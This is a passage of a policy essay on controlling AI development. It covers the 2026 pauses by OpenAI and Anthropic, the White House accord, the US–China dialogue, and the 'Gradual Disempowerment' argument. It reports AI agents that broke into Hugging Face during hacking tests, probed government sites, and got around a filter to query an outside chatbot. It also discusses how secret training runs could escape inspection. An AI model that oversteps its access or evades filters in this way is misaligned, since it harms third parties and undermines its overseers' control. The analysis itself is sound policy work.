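AI looks harder to control than recombinant DNA or cloning on most of these counts. Private investors pay for it, so no public funder can stop it by withdrawing grants, and both companies and governments expect large advantages from being first. Chips offer the best alternative means of control, because a large training run needs a great many of them and they use too much electricity to hide easily. But inspectors can't necessarily tell what a data centre is computing, and they could easily miss a training run that used a better algorithm and fewer chips.

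### Pauses and agreements in 2026

Several AI companies paused work in 2026 after their own systems misbehaved. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its latest models' training for two weeks, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

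In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press reports differ about why. The Press Trust of India, in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026), traced the decision to an agent that got around a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" (September 2026), linked it to incidents during the summer. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

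These pauses are good evidence that the process can be stopped briefly, since companies with billions of dollars at stake did so. But a two-week pause is short compared with the three months or more it takes to train a large model. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again. Pausing to fix a problem is little evidence of whether a company would stop permanently.

Promises to stop had meanwhile become weaker. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its revised policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what one would expect from the first table, where a company that pauses while its rival races gets the worst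 result. A company may be sincere when it makes a pledge with this exception, but the exception is most likely to apply when the race is close, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier": placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. ANI's report "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (September 2026) says that Anthropic committed only to the first step, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This is a sensible start because evaluators would improve the odds of catching a company that cheats. But they would first need an agreed limit to check, which is part of the second step. A few days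 later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026).

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement" (September 2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court could enforce it. An auditor might find something that embarrassed a company into stopping. But the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

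There is even less to enforce between countries. On 25 September, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios described the plan in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack. But it relies on each side to report its own accidents, so it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. The dialogue could do more to change what each side expects of the other, which matters because a joint pause can't begin until each side thinks the other might agree to one.

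Laws would bind companies that don't want to cooperate, but they have been slow to arrive. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, some of those rules will take effect after one has been built.

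### Gradual disempowerment

All these measures depend on people at some point seeing a danger and wanting to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without such a point, even if there is no sudden leap in ability and no machine plots against anyone.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People vote and choose what to buy, but firms also need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence even without a law granting it, because a government that treats its population badly enough faces strikes, emigration and falling revenue.

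If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, each firm and government has a reason to use it, and each one that does makes people a little less necessary. Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that collects most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. People could become less necessary to culture too, if machines came to write most of what they read and provide much of their companionship. The competition game applies here as well, because anyone who saw the danger and refused to take part would lose business to those who took part.

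In a slow transition, what Collingridge calls entrenchment takes longer, so people have more time to discover harms and correct them. But they also need something to prompt them to act. Suppose taxes on human work provide 80% of a government's revenue, and the share falls by three percentage points a year. After 20 years it is down to 20%, and citizens have lost much of their bargaining power, although no single year looked very different from the one before. An AI breaking into a power station would at least give people a clear reason to respond immediately.

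One objection is that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners produce little, but politicians court them because they vote. The example is encouraging, but it comes from a world where human officials count the votes, human soldiers obey the result, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that once institutions no longer needed people, laws and elections would be the only things protecting human influence. They don't claim that these would stop working overnight.

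Another objection is that people could use AI to protect their interests, by having it monitor officials or explain complicated laws. This might work well, but it would work much less well if the companies and governments that needed watching had more capable systems than ordinary citizens could access.

People could also decide in advance what would prompt them to act. A legislature might track the share of government revenue that comes from human work, or the share of important decisions that officials approve without understanding them, and require a public vote before either crossed a chosen limit. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would press to loosen it as it came closer. It would be easiest to set while governments still depended on people's work and taxes.
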